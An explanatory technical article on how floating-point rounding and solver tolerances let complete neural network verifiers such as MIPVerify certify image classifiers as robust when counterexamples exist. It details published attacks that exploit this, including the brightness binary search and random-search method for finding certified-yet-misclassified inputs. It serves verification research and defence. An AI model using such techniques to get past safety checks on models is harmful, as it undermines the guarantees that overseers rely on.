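# How floating-point error makes complete neural network verifiers give false guarantees

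## What a complete verifier computes, and in which arithmetic

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in some region. Testing cannot do this because the region contains far too many inputs to try one at a time. The usual motive is to rule out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network classifies differently. Many verifiers may answer "unknown". A complete verifier is designed to settle every query, given enough time, by either proving the property or returning a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

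That guarantee is a theorem about real numbers. But the verifier and the network it checks both run on computers, which store most numbers with a fixed count of digits and round the result of nearly every operation. Rounding can therefore lead a complete verifier to a false safe verdict, declaring that a property holds although a counterexample exists.

### The robustness query

Most work on complete verification concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, to every number in the result. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If every operation is exact, the weights and biases define a function $f$ from input vectors to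 score vectors, called the real-number network. Each ReLU is two straight lines joined at zero, so $f$ is piecewise linear, and the method below depends on that.

The property that verifiers check most often is local robustness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, fix an input $x$ of class $c$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and ask whether every valid input $x'$ with $|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$ in each coordinate $i$ still gets class $c$. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel move by up to a tenth of the full range, all at once and in any combination. The margin turns this into a question about one number:

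$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(x').$$

If the margin is positive on the whole region, the network is robust at $x$. An input with a negative margin is a counterexample. If the margin is exactly zero, two classes tie, and the outcome depends on a convention. Tjeng and colleagues' written definition requires the right class to score higher than every other class, but their constraint for a counterexample admits only inputs where the right class scores strictly lower than some other class. Ties are a corner case in real arithmetic, but rounding can make two different scores equal.

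A verifier looks for an $x'$ in the region with a negative margin and reports the network safe if it can show that none exists. Incomplete verifiers search an enlarged set of outputs that contains all the reachable ones and some others, so a counterexample may be an output the network cannot produce, and the query stays open. Complete verifiers reason about the exact set of reachable outputs. Tjeng and colleagues used one to determine the exact error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier under perturbations of radius 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate of robustness for the rest.

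### From a ReLU to four inequalities

Their verifier, MIPVerify, passes the query to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A MILP maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to integers. The operations with weights and biases, the region around $x$ and the comparison of two scores are already linear, so only the ReLU has to be rewritten in this form.

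Let $z$ be the input of one ReLU and $y$ its output, and suppose that $l\le z\le u$ for known limits $l$ and $u$. If $u\le 0$, the output is always zero and the verifier can write $y=0$. If $l\ge 0$, the ReLU changes nothing and the verifier can write $y=z$. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. For an unstable unit, whose input can have either sign, they introduce a binary variable $a$ and four inequalities:

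$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

When $a=1$, the last inequality becomes $y\le z$. Together with $y\ge z$ this gives $y=z$, and $y\ge0$ then requires $z\ge0$. When $a=0$, the third inequality becomes $y\le0$. Together with $y\ge0$ this gives $y=0$, and $y\ge z$ then requires $z\le0$. The two cases combined reproduce the ReLU exactly.

A network with one input $x$ and one hidden neuron computes $z=2x-1$ and $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Class A has the fixed score 0.3, and class B has the score $y$. At $x=0.4$, $z=-0.2$ and $y=0$, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.3. To check robustness with $\varepsilon=0.3$, the verifier considers every input $x'$ in $[0.1,\,0.7]$. Over this range $z$ lies in $[-0.8,\,0.4]$, so the unit is unstable. The verifier encodes it with a binary variable $a$ and the constraints $y\ge z$, $y\ge0$, $y\le0.4a$ and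 $y\le z+0.8(1-a)$. A counterexample also needs $y>0.3$. Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, which is too small. Setting $a=1$ gives $y=2x'-1$, which exceeds 0.3 when $x'>0.65$. The verifier therefore reports a counterexample; at $x'=0.7$, for instance, the margin is $0.3-0.4=-0.1$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $x'$ is at most 0.6 and $z$ at most 0.2, so $y\le0.2$ for either value of $a$. The constraints then have no solution, and the verifier reports that the network is safe.

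The restriction of $a$ to whole numbers carries real weight. Allow $a=0.5$ in the example with $\varepsilon=0.3$, and the point $z=-0.2$, $y=0.2$ satisfies all four inequalities, although the ReLU of $-0.2$ is 0. MILP solvers start from exactly this loosened problem, a plain linear program, because it is cheap to solve. They then fix binary variables to 0 or 1 one after another, solve a linear program for each case, and discard the cases that cannot contain a solution. (In practice they also accept values of $a$ that are merely close to 0 or 1.)

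All this depends on the limits $l$ and $u$, and MIPVerify spends much of its effort tightening them before the main search. It begins with interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each term in a neuron's sum independently. This is fast, but the limits are often loose. If two neurons both compute $x'$ on $[0.1,\,0.7]$ and a third subtracts one from the other, interval arithmetic gives the third the range $[-0.6,\,0.6]$, although its value is always 0. Where the sign of a neuron's input remains in doubt, the verifier solves one linear program for the neuron's smallest value and another for its largest, using the loosened constraints of the earlier layers. It stops as soon as one limit settles the sign, because the neuron then needs no binary variable. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a final pass that runs the full MILP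 on single neurons with an early cut-off.

On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues report a mean of 3.52 seconds per query with all their optimisations, 7.77 seconds if the linear programs run straight away without interval arithmetic, and 57.96 seconds if the limits ignore the small region around the image. The method could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs only because of stable units, since *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which calls MIPVerify "sound and complete", gives its running time as exponential in the number of unstable ones. The proof also depends on the limits, because the four inequalities are equivalent to the ReLU only if $l$ and $u$ enclose every value that $z$ can take. Limits that are too loose slow the search, but a limit that is too tight removes genuine inputs from it.

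### Other routes to the same answer

Other complete verifiers split the problem into the same two cases per neuron but organise the search differently. Verifiers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Reluplex from 2017 and the newer NeuralSAT, use a logic engine to choose which ReLUs are active, pass the resulting linear constraints to a second component, and learn from each contradiction which combinations to avoid. Bound propagation uses no optimisation solver. It passes lower and upper limits, either numbers or linear functions, through the network layer by layer, which suits graphics processors well but leaves many queries undecided. Branch and bound makes it complete by splitting the input region or an unstable neuron into cases, bounding each case, and splitting again where the bound is too loose. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network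 Verification at the Software Level*, consider this combination the most effective approach at present. α,β-CROWN uses it, and ranks first among seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The categories overlap, since α,β-CROWN switches to a MILP for smaller networks and NeuralSAT calls the commercial solver Gurobi for its linear programs.

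All of these designs are complete on paper, but that doesn't determine which arithmetic a program uses. α,β-CROWN's developers list both 32-bit and 64-bit floating point among its modes.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has the form $s\cdot 2^e$, where the significand $s$ has a fixed number of binary digits and the exponent $e$ places the binary point. Binary64, or double precision, has a 53-bit significand (hardware stores only 52 of the bits, because the leading bit of an ordinary number is always 1), an 11-bit exponent and a sign bit. Binary32, or single precision, has a 24-bit significand and an 8-bit exponent. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) gives the precision as about 16 decimal digits for binary64 and 7 for binary32. Binary32 is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to Manino and colleagues, and some accelerators favour 16-bit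 or even 8-bit formats.

Because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, the gaps between them grow as the numbers get larger. In binary64 the gap is $2^{-52}$ between 1 and 2, and 2 between $2^{53}$ and $2^{54}$. When the exact result of an operation falls into a gap, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearest representable number, and if it lies exactly halfway, to the neighbour whose last digit is even. Except for very large and very small results, each such rounding in binary64 changes a number by at most one part in $2^{53}$. Rounding affects the worked example above before any arithmetic starts, because 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 have no finite binary expansion and a program stores nearby numbers instead.

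Errors of that size are harmless in a single operation, but they can matter in a sum. In binary64, evaluating $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53}+1$ lies halfway between the representable numbers $2^{53}$ and $2^{53}+2$, and the tie rounds to $2^{53}$, whose last significand bit is 0. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1, although the two orders are equivalent in real arithmetic. This loss of a small addend next to a large one is called absorption. In binary32, adding 1 is already absorbed at $2^{24}$, a little under 17 million. Order also matters for numbers of ordinary size, but the effect is smaller. In binary64, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ by one unit in the last place.

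A neuron with several hundred inputs computes a long sum, and the programmer rarely chooses the order of the additions. Libraries divide the sum among processor lanes and threads, and some use fast convolution algorithms that compute different intermediate values. Manino and colleagues point out that the deviations compound, so different optimisations give different outputs. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations.

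### Three computations that can disagree

Three different calculations use the same weights. The first is the real-number network $f$. The second is the deployed network $\hat f$, which a particular program on a particular machine computes with its own precision and order of operations. The third is the verifier's calculation, which is usually in floating point too. The solver's internal heuristics choose its order of operations, and Zombori and colleagues stress that users can hardly control this order in commercial solvers.

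The word "sound" is therefore incomplete until one adds what the verifier is sound about. For a robustness query with input $x$, class $c$ and radius $\varepsilon$:

- A verifier is *sound for the real-number network* if it answers "safe" only when no real vector $x'$ in the region has a negative margin under $f$.
- A verifier is *sound for the deployed network* if it answers "safe" only when $\hat f$ assigns class $c$ to every floating-point vector $x'$ in the region.

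The set in the second definition is finite but too large to enumerate, because binary32 has about a billion values between 0 and 1 and a small image has hundreds of pixels.

Neither kind of soundness implies the other. For example, a neuron might add $2^{53}$, an input $t$ between 0 and 1, and $-2^{53}$, after which the network picks class B if the sum exceeds 0.5 and class A otherwise. In real arithmetic the sum is $t$, so the claim "class A for every $t$" is false, with $t=1$ as a counterexample. A program that adds from left to right in binary64 always gets 0, so the claim is true for that program. If another program with the same weights cancels the two large terms first, it gets $t$, and the claim is false again.

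Manino and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. In real arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but in binary32 it can. The program returns 0.9375 at $x=15$ and 0.93749994 at the slightly larger $x=15.00000286$. The error comes from the addition in the denominator. The exact sum $16.00000286$ lies halfway between two representable numbers and is rounded up, which makes the denominator slightly too large. A proof that SoftSign is monotone would therefore be correct for the real function but wrong for the code.

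Zombori and colleagues object that the literature almost always tries to verify the network in exact arithmetic, $f$, without saying so. They consider the deployed network a more appropriate target, though a harder one. They add that most complete verifiers cannot soundly verify even $f$, because they use floating point internally "without any hard guarantees for precision". A false safe verdict can therefore arise in two ways. Rounding in the verifier may lead it to a false conclusion about $f$, or the verifier may be right about $f$ but the deployed network may differ from $f$ near the decision boundary.

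The standard file formats have made it difficult to say which object a query is about. Most tools read networks in ONNX, an exchange format that records the layers and weights. Manino and colleagues note that an ONNX file omits too many implementation details for verification of the running program. Queries are written in a companion language, VNN-LIB, whose first version gave users no way to specify a number type. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), every declared input and output has a type, such as float32. A user who chooses the special type "real" explicitly permits the solver to treat the network as a function on the reals, and accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as executed. The float types are less well defined, because their meaning comes from the model format and ONNX has no formal semantics yet. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for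 a subset of the format, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date.

An outsider can also check a "violated" verdict more easily than a "safe" one, because a counterexample is an input that anyone can run through the network. In the 2025 competition, some tools reported outputs that differed from those of the standard ONNX runtime, so Kaulen and colleagues discarded the reported outputs and judged every counterexample by running the network in that runtime. A "safe" verdict comes with no input to run, and when no other tool produced a valid counterexample, the organisers had nothing to test it against.

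## How rounding and solver tolerances can produce a false safe verdict

A verifier such as MIPVerify answers "safe" when its MILP solver has searched for a counterexample and ruled out every place where one could be. That answer can be false only if an error excludes a real counterexample from the search. Many numerical errors instead make the solver accept points it should reject, which causes false alarms. An error's effect therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, and the direction depends on which step of the solver makes the error.

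### How a solver rules out counterexamples

A verifier can check robustness in two ways. It can add the constraint that another class outscores the right one, and treat the solver's answer "infeasible" as "safe". Or it can compute the smallest margin by which the right class outscores the others in the input region. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes MIPVerify in the second form, where the network counts as robust if the minimum is above zero. The solver doesn't need to find the exact minimum, because a positive lower bound is enough to show that the network is robust.

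The solver starts with presolve, which rewrites the model as a smaller one with the same answer. Presolve tightens the limits on variables, fixes those that can take only one value, and uses equations to replace one variable with a combination of others. These steps create new coefficients and constants by adding and multiplying old ones, and the results are rounded. Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* warns that presolve can contribute to numerical trouble, and advises users to compare the range of coefficients before and after it. If the range gets much wider, the guide suggests switching off the substitutions or all of presolve.

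The solver next solves the linear relaxation, in which binary variables may take fractional values. The usual method, simplex, works with a basis, which is a set of as many variables as there are constraints. Their values are determined once every other variable is fixed at one of its limits. According to slides by Gurobi (2023), the solver must also verify feasibility or prove infeasibility, and verify optimality or prove unboundedness. It does this by solving two systems of linear equations, one for the variables and one for the dual values, which are weights on the constraints that turn them into a bound on the objective. Solving each system introduces rounding errors, and the condition number of the basis limits how far a small relative error can grow in the solution. At a condition number of $10^7$, binary64 errors of about $10^{-16}$ grow to at most about $10^{-9}$. At $10^{17}$, the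 solution may have no correct digits.

Solvers also add cuts, extra inequalities that in exact arithmetic exclude fractional points but no whole-number solutions. A cut with rounded coefficients can exclude a valid whole-number solution, and Gurobi's guide lists cuts as another possible source of trouble.

Finally, the solver branches by fixing the binary variables one after another. It discards a branch if the branch's relaxation has no solution or if the lower bound rules out a counterexample there. A "safe" verdict means the solver discarded every branch. A query with thousands of branches therefore depends on thousands of linear program results, and wrongly discarding one branch can lose the only counterexample.

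Users cannot easily audit a solver's result. For a linear program, Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* recommends checking the final primal and dual constraint violations to establish that the solution is optimal up to the tolerances. The guide offers no simple check for problems with integer variables, and the company says it cannot provide a mathematical proof that the returned solution is optimal.

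### The default tolerances

Solvers need a tolerance because rounding can make consistent equations inconsistent. For example, suppose a problem contains the equations $x=0.1$, $y=0.2$ and $x+y=0.3$. In binary64, the stored 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.30000000000000004, which differs from the stored 0.3. A solver that required exact equality would declare these equations infeasible.

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* lists three default tolerances. A constraint $a\cdot x\le b$ counts as satisfied if the computed left side exceeds $b$ by at most $10^{-6}$. An integer variable counts as an integer if it lies within $10^{-5}$ of one. The conditions on the dual values, which certify that a linear program has reached its optimum, also have a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Users can lower the constraint and integrality tolerances to a minimum of $10^{-9}$, according to Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* and *IntFeasTol*.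 For linear programs, the open-source solver HiGHS has a stricter default of $10^{-7}$ for both primal and dual feasibility, according to its *List of options*.

Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, so the same $10^{-6}$ applies to a quantity near 1 and to one near a billion. They also let the solver accept points that slightly violate the constraints. For example, Gurobi describes a model that requires $x\le 0$ and $x\ge 10^{-10}$. No real number satisfies both, but $x=0$ satisfies both within the tolerance, so the solver may report the model as feasible or infeasible. Both answers are valid under Gurobi's rules, because the solver accepts a point that slightly violates the constraints if it finds one but does not search for such points.

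### An inactive neuron that outputs 10

The ReLU encoding multiplies the integrality tolerance by the limits on the neuron. Suppose that a verifier knows only that $z$ lies between $-10^6$ and $10^6$. The four inequalities are then

$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le 10^6 a,\qquad y\le z+10^6(1-a).$$

For $z=-3$ the neuron is inactive, and the only exact solution is $a=0$, $y=0$. But the solver also accepts $a=10^{-5}$ as zero. The third inequality then becomes $y\le 10$ and the fourth becomes $y\le 999{,}987$, so the neuron can output anything from 0 to 10. The same problem occurs when the neuron is active. With $a=0.99999$, which the solver accepts as 1, a neuron with input 2 can output anything from 2 to 12.

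Gurobi works through the same arithmetic for constraints of the form $x\le My$ with a binary $y$, and Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls the resulting leak "trickle flow". The leak is proportional to $M$, so if the modeller knows that $x$ never exceeds $10^3$, reducing $M$ from $10^6$ to $10^3$ shrinks the leak from 10 to 0.01. The bound tightening in MIPVerify therefore improves accuracy as well as speed. Lowering the integrality tolerance to its minimum of $10^{-9}$ would still leave a leak of 0.001 when $M=10^6$. Indicator constraints, which state directly that one variable is zero when another is, may be more accurate but often take longer to solve.

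Loosening the constraints cannot by itself produce a false safe verdict. Let $S$ be the set of points that satisfy the constraints exactly, and $S_\tau$ the set that satisfies them within the tolerances. Every point of $S$ is also in $S_\tau$, so if $S_\tau$ is empty, $S$ is too, and the smallest margin over $S_\tau$ is never larger than the smallest margin over $S$. A solver that solved the loosened problem exactly would make mistakes only by reporting counterexamples that don't exist.

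Running the network on a false counterexample reveals the error. In the one-neuron example of the previous section, class A has the fixed score 0.3 and class B has the score $y$. If the solver returns $y=10$ for an input at which the neuron is inactive, the network outputs $y=0$ and still predicts A.

The verifier must still respond correctly to that failed check. Suppose the spurious point has a margin of $-9.7$ and a real counterexample elsewhere has a margin of $-0.1$. A solver that minimises the margin will discard the branch with the real counterexample, because no point in it has a margin below $-9.7$. The verifier then runs the network on the reported input, and the network classifies it correctly. The verifier may answer "unknown", or exclude the spurious point and resume the search. If it answered "safe", the guarantee would be false, because the discarded branch contains a real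 counterexample.

### Errors that remove real counterexamples

A verifier can miss counterexamples if it computes neuron limits that are too tight. In the same one-neuron example with $\varepsilon=0.3$, the correct upper limit on $z$ is 0.4 and a counterexample needs $y>0.3$. If the verifier computed the limit as 0.25, the constraint $y\le 0.25a$ would exclude every counterexample, and the solver would correctly report that the wrong model has no solution. Ordinary rounding changes 0.4 only in about the sixteenth digit, which the constraint tolerance easily covers, but absorption can cause a much larger error. For a neuron that adds $2^{54}$, an input $t$ between 0 and 1, and $-2^{54}$, interval arithmetic with ordinary rounding computes the upper limit as $2^{54}+1-2^{54}$, which gives 0 when evaluated from left to right. The verifier then classes the neuron as stable and fixes its output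 at zero. The exact neuron outputs $t$, but the active case never reaches the solver, so even a perfect solver would miss every counterexample that depends on it.

MIPVerify also computes neuron limits by linear programming, and the solver's optimality tolerance can make those limits too tight. Suppose the solver must maximise $5\cdot10^{-7}\,t$ for $t$ between 0 and $10^6$. At $t=0$ the objective increases by $5\cdot10^{-7}$ per unit of $t$, which is below the tolerance of $10^{-6}$, so the stopping rule allows the solver to return 0 as the maximum. The true maximum is 0.5. A real solver would probably avoid this error on such a simple problem by rescaling or presolving, but the stopping rule does not guarantee this. In general, the error can be as large as the tolerance times the range of each variable, summed over the variables.

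Loosening the optimality conditions can produce a false safe verdict, even though it only adds solutions, because the added solutions belong to the dual problem. Each dual solution gives a lower bound on the margin, and the added ones can give bounds that don't hold. If the lower bound comes out too high, the solver can discard a branch that contains a negative margin.

Gurobi treats any constraint coefficient smaller than $10^{-13}$ in absolute value as zero. Suppose a network computes $h=10^{14}x$ in one layer and $z=10^{-14}h-0.5$ in the next, for $x$ between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, $z=x-0.5$, so the neuron with input $z$ is active when $x>0.5$. If the solver drops the small coefficient before combining the two equations, it gets $z=-0.5$ for every input, and the neuron is never active. A deployed binary32 network can represent both weights accurately, because binary32 precision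 is relative and both weights are well within its range. A "safe" verdict that relied on this neuron staying inactive would therefore be false for both the real-number network and the deployed one. With different signs, dropping the coefficient could instead produce false counterexamples.

Presolve can also lose a constant. When it fixes several variables, it moves their contributions into one running total on the right-hand side. If a bias of 1 is added to $2^{54}$ in that total, the bias is lost to rounding.

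**Infeasibility proofs that only nearly hold.** A solver shows that a linear program has no solution by combining its constraints, with suitable weights, into a contradiction such as $1\le 0$. The weights come from a linear system that the solver solves in floating point, and it checks the result with a tolerance. Take two constraints:

$$s\le t,\qquad (1-10^{-9})\,t+1\le s.$$

Adding them gives $1\le 10^{-9}\,t$. If the solver treats the leftover coefficient $10^{-9}$ as zero, the inequality becomes $1\le 0$ and the solver declares the program infeasible. This is correct if $t$ cannot exceed a million, because the right side is then at most 0.001, but wrong if $t$ can reach $10^9$, because $s=t=10^9$ is then a solution. Validating the proof therefore requires multiplying the leftover coefficient by the largest value of the variable and comparing the product with the constant on the left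 side. The proof can also fail at much smaller values of $t$. If the constant in the second constraint is $10^{-7}$ instead of 1, a solution exists once $t$ can reach 100.

Gurobi documents a solvable model, unrelated to neural networks, that its solver rejects after rescaling. The model, pilotnov, has 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. A script multiplies its columns by random factors, which in exact arithmetic only changes the units. With factors of up to $10^3$ in either direction, the condition number rises from about $4\cdot10^7$ to $2\cdot10^{17}$, but the solver returns the same optimum to ten digits, which is possible because the condition number describes the worst case. With factors of up to $10^7$, the optimum is still the same, but the solver warns of a constraint violation of 839,220 in the original units. With factors of up to $10^8$, the solver stops after 0.01 seconds and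 reports "Infeasible or unbounded model". A robustness query cannot be unbounded because every variable has finite limits, so a verifier that trusted this status would conclude that the query is infeasible and answer "safe". Gurobi says that this is not a bug and attributes it to fixed tolerances and the changed geometry of the problem. It recommends coefficients that span at most six orders of magnitude.

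If the solver minimises the margin, it stops when its lower bound is close enough to the best margin found so far. Gurobi's default relative gap, *MIPGap*, is $10^{-4}$. This is harmless for a robustness query because the solver measures the gap relative to the best margin found. If that margin is positive and the lower bound is within 0.01% of it, the lower bound is positive too. The default absolute gap, *MIPGapAbs*, is $10^{-10}$. It could hide a sign change only if a verifier used the best margin instead of the lower bound, and then only for margins below $10^{-10}$. The greater risk is that the lower bound itself is too high, for the reasons above, which can make the solver discard a branch it should have searched.

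When the true minimum margin is smaller in magnitude than the solver's error, the verdict can be wrong. For example, if the true minimum is $-10^{-7}$, a solver whose result is off by $10^{-6}$ can return a positive value. Queries with such small margins are easy to find. Jia and Rinard prove that for any continuous network that is robust at some input of class $t$ and does not assign class $t$ to everything, there are inputs whose smallest margin in the surrounding region is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. The smallest margin changes continuously as the input moves from a robust point to a misclassified one, so it passes through every small positive value. In their own search, they allow an empirically chosen $3\cdot10^{-6}$ for numerical error in the verifier. This is three times Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance, which is consistent with the tolerances setting the scale of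 the error on ordinary networks but does not prove it.

### What the published attacks reveal about the cause

The experiments that fooled MIPVerify did not identify which of these errors was responsible. Zombori and colleagues built networks around a neuron whose exact maximum is $\omega-\omega+1$ for a very large weight $\omega$, and tested them with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. All three found the problem infeasible. Zombori and colleagues attribute this to absorption, a type of roundoff error, but they describe the heuristics of commercial solvers as a black box and do not trace the error to a particular step. Jia and Rinard likewise only query the verifier and read its output. Any link between a published false verdict and a single tolerance is therefore an inference.

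The integrality leak is an unlikely cause of the failure that Zombori and colleagues observed, because it adds solutions and the solvers reported that there were none. A tiny margin is also unlikely, since they designed the network to switch between two very different outputs. An upper limit of 0 for the critical neuron would explain the result under all three solvers, because MIPVerify does its interval arithmetic before the main search whichever solver it uses. But the solvers could also have lost the 1 independently, in presolve or in a linear system, and their agreement does not rule that out. Logging the neuron limits and the presolved model could settle the question for GLPK, whose source code is public.

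### Why tighter tolerances do not cure absorption

A solver applies its tolerance to a violation it has already computed, so changing the tolerance cannot correct rounding errors in that number. Suppose a neuron computes $z=2^{54}+t-2^{54}$ with $t=1$, so the true value is $z=1$. The solver checks a candidate by evaluating $2^{54}+t-2^{54}-z$ from left to right and comparing the result with zero. The first addition rounds $2^{54}+1$ to $2^{54}$, because neighbouring binary64 numbers at $2^{54}$ are 4 apart. The wrong candidate $z=0$ therefore has a computed violation of exactly 0 and passes however small the tolerance is. The correct candidate $z=1$ has a computed violation of 1 and fails even at $10^{-2}$, the loosest tolerance Gurobi permits for constraints.

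Tightening the feasibility tolerance can even make false safe verdicts more likely. AIMMS's *Feasibility*, a page in the manual of a modelling system that calls Gurobi, warns that Gurobi "may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible" if the tolerance is too low, because the tolerance also covers the solver's own rounding. Near $10^{10}$, neighbouring binary64 numbers are about $1.9\cdot10^{-6}$ apart, so one rounding step already exceeds the default tolerance, and the solver may reject a true solution. Loosening the tolerance does not give a guarantee either, because the solver doesn't search the grey zone systematically. Gurobi's guide calls changes to the tolerances "generally not helpful" for numerical issues and recommends reformulating the model. Jia and Rinard say that no parameter tuning can fix the problem for verifiers. A verifier could require a margin above a fixed buffer,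 say $10^{-4}$, instead of above zero. That would cover many small errors, but absorption can produce errors larger than any fixed buffer. Safe dual bounds, which a later section covers, instead compute the necessary correction for each linear program.

Higher precision helps but does not rule out a false safe verdict. Gurobi's NumericFocus setting, which is meant for numerically difficult problems, can switch parts of the computation to quadruple precision. The standard quadruple format has a 113-bit significand, so adding 1 to $2^{54}$ is exact, but someone who chooses the network's weights can make them large enough for rounding to occur again. Zombori and colleagues also object that if the verifier uses more precision than the network, a designer can build a network whose own rounding changes its behaviour when it runs, and the verifier will not reproduce that rounding.

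## Searching trained networks for inputs that contradict the verifier

Most of the failures described so far need unusual weights, such as $2^{54}$ beside 1. With ordinary weights the verifier's errors are usually tiny, but Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker who cannot change the network can still exploit them by choosing the input. In work presented at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021, they trained two image classifiers and then, without changing the weights, searched for images that MIPVerify reports as robust even though the network, when run, misclassifies a permitted variation of them.

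### What counts as a success

The search looks for a starting image $x_0$ and a variation $x_1$. For a class $t$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, the pair is a success if it meets four conditions:

- $x_1$ is a valid image and differs from $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every pixel.
- The verifier reports that the network is robust at $x_0$ for radius $\varepsilon$.
- The deployed network assigns class $t$ to $x_0$.
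- The deployed network assigns some other class to $x_1$.

The real-number network appears in none of these conditions, and this limits what a success can prove.

The best choice of $x_0$ is a barely robust image. Let $\rho(x)$ be the smallest exact margin of class $t$ among the valid images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Jia and Rinard's theorem guarantees that barely robust images exist, because $\rho$ changes continuously as $x$ moves from a robust image to a misclassified one.

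Dimming a robust image is a simple way to get from one to the other. It multiplies every pixel by a brightness $\alpha$ that falls from 1 to 0, where the image is black. If the network doesn't put the black image in class $t$, the margin of $t$ there is zero or negative, so $\rho$ must reach zero at some brightness along the way. If it does, dimming may never reach the edge, but some other path will. Better training can move this edge but cannot remove it, because a classifier that uses more than one class has to switch between them somewhere.

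### From a robust image to a wrong verdict

Jia and Rinard start with a test image that MIPVerify reports as robust. They use binary search on its brightness to find where the verifier's answer flips, between a brightness it reports as robust and one it does not. Each call to the verifier halves the interval, so twenty calls narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. They keep the image on the robust side, $x_0$, and call it quasi-safe.

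Jia and Rinard next have the verifier find the image within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ that has the smallest margin. MIPVerify can do this because its objective is adjustable. According to *Single Image*, a page of the tool's documentation, the default setting looks for the closest adversarial example, while the "worst" setting looks for the input at which the target class leads the other classes by the largest gap. At the edge of robustness, the resulting image lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, by the verifier's calculations. They call this image quasi-adversarial. Some implementations already misclassify it because their rounding errors differ from the verifier's.

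If the implementation still classifies the image correctly, a random search on the same implementation tries to reduce the margin below zero. In each round, the program adds tiny random numbers to a small patch of the image, runs the network, and keeps the change if the margin shrinks. It picks patches that contribute independently to the output, so it can improve them one at a time. After its last round, it reports success if the margin is below zero.

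Random changes suit this search better than the gradient steps that adversarial attacks normally use. Near the boundary, the computed margin is the exact margin plus a rounding error that varies irregularly from one input to the next, and the gradient describes only the exact margin. The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) likewise samples floating-point neighbours of a promising image, because favourable rounding need not follow the gradient.

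The search must also stay exactly within the radius. Otherwise, an input it finds might lie outside the radius and be accepted only because the program rounded its distance from $x_0$ down. The program therefore computes the lowest and highest allowed values of each pixel and moves them inwards, one representable number at a time, until their differences from $x_0$ are at most $\varepsilon$ in both binary32 and binary64. Every random change stays within these limits.

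### 82 successes in 320 cases

Jia and Rinard ran the search on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both networks have two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. Training used adversarial examples and a penalty that favours stable ReLUs, which speeds up verification. MIPVerify could prove robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1 and for 44.73% of the CIFAR10 test images at a radius of 2/255.

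The verifier took most of the running time, so they sampled only 32 verified test images from each set. They ran each image through five PyTorch implementations of the same network: matrix multiplication and ordinary convolution on the CPU, and both of these plus Winograd convolution on a graphics card. Winograd algorithms transform tiles of the image, multiply the transformed values and transform the products back. This takes fewer multiplications than ordinary convolution, but the transformations add rounding errors.

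| Implementation | MNIST, successes out of 32 | CIFAR10, successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, convolution | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10. It succeeded at least once against every implementation. The Winograd convolution accounts for 32 of the successes, although it was used in only a fifth of the cases.

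The margin that the implementation computes for the quasi-adversarial image predicts fairly well whether the random search will succeed. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where this initial margin was below $8.3\cdot10^{-7}$. In 18 of these the margin was already negative, so the quasi-adversarial image was itself a counterexample to the verifier's verdict and no random search was needed. In the other 47 successes the initial margin was larger, up to $3.2\cdot10^{-4}$.

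The failed searches had larger starting margins, up to 3.7, too large for rounding error in such a network to overcome. Jia and Rinard suggest that the verifier may have run out of time before it found the smallest margin, leaving the random search to start far from the decision boundary, or that its arithmetic may have differed from the implementation's. A failed search is therefore no evidence that the dimmed image is safe, and a faster verifier might well have raised the count above 82. The rate of 82 in 320 also does not estimate how often a verified image is unsafe, because the search moves every image to the place where a wrong verdict is most likely.

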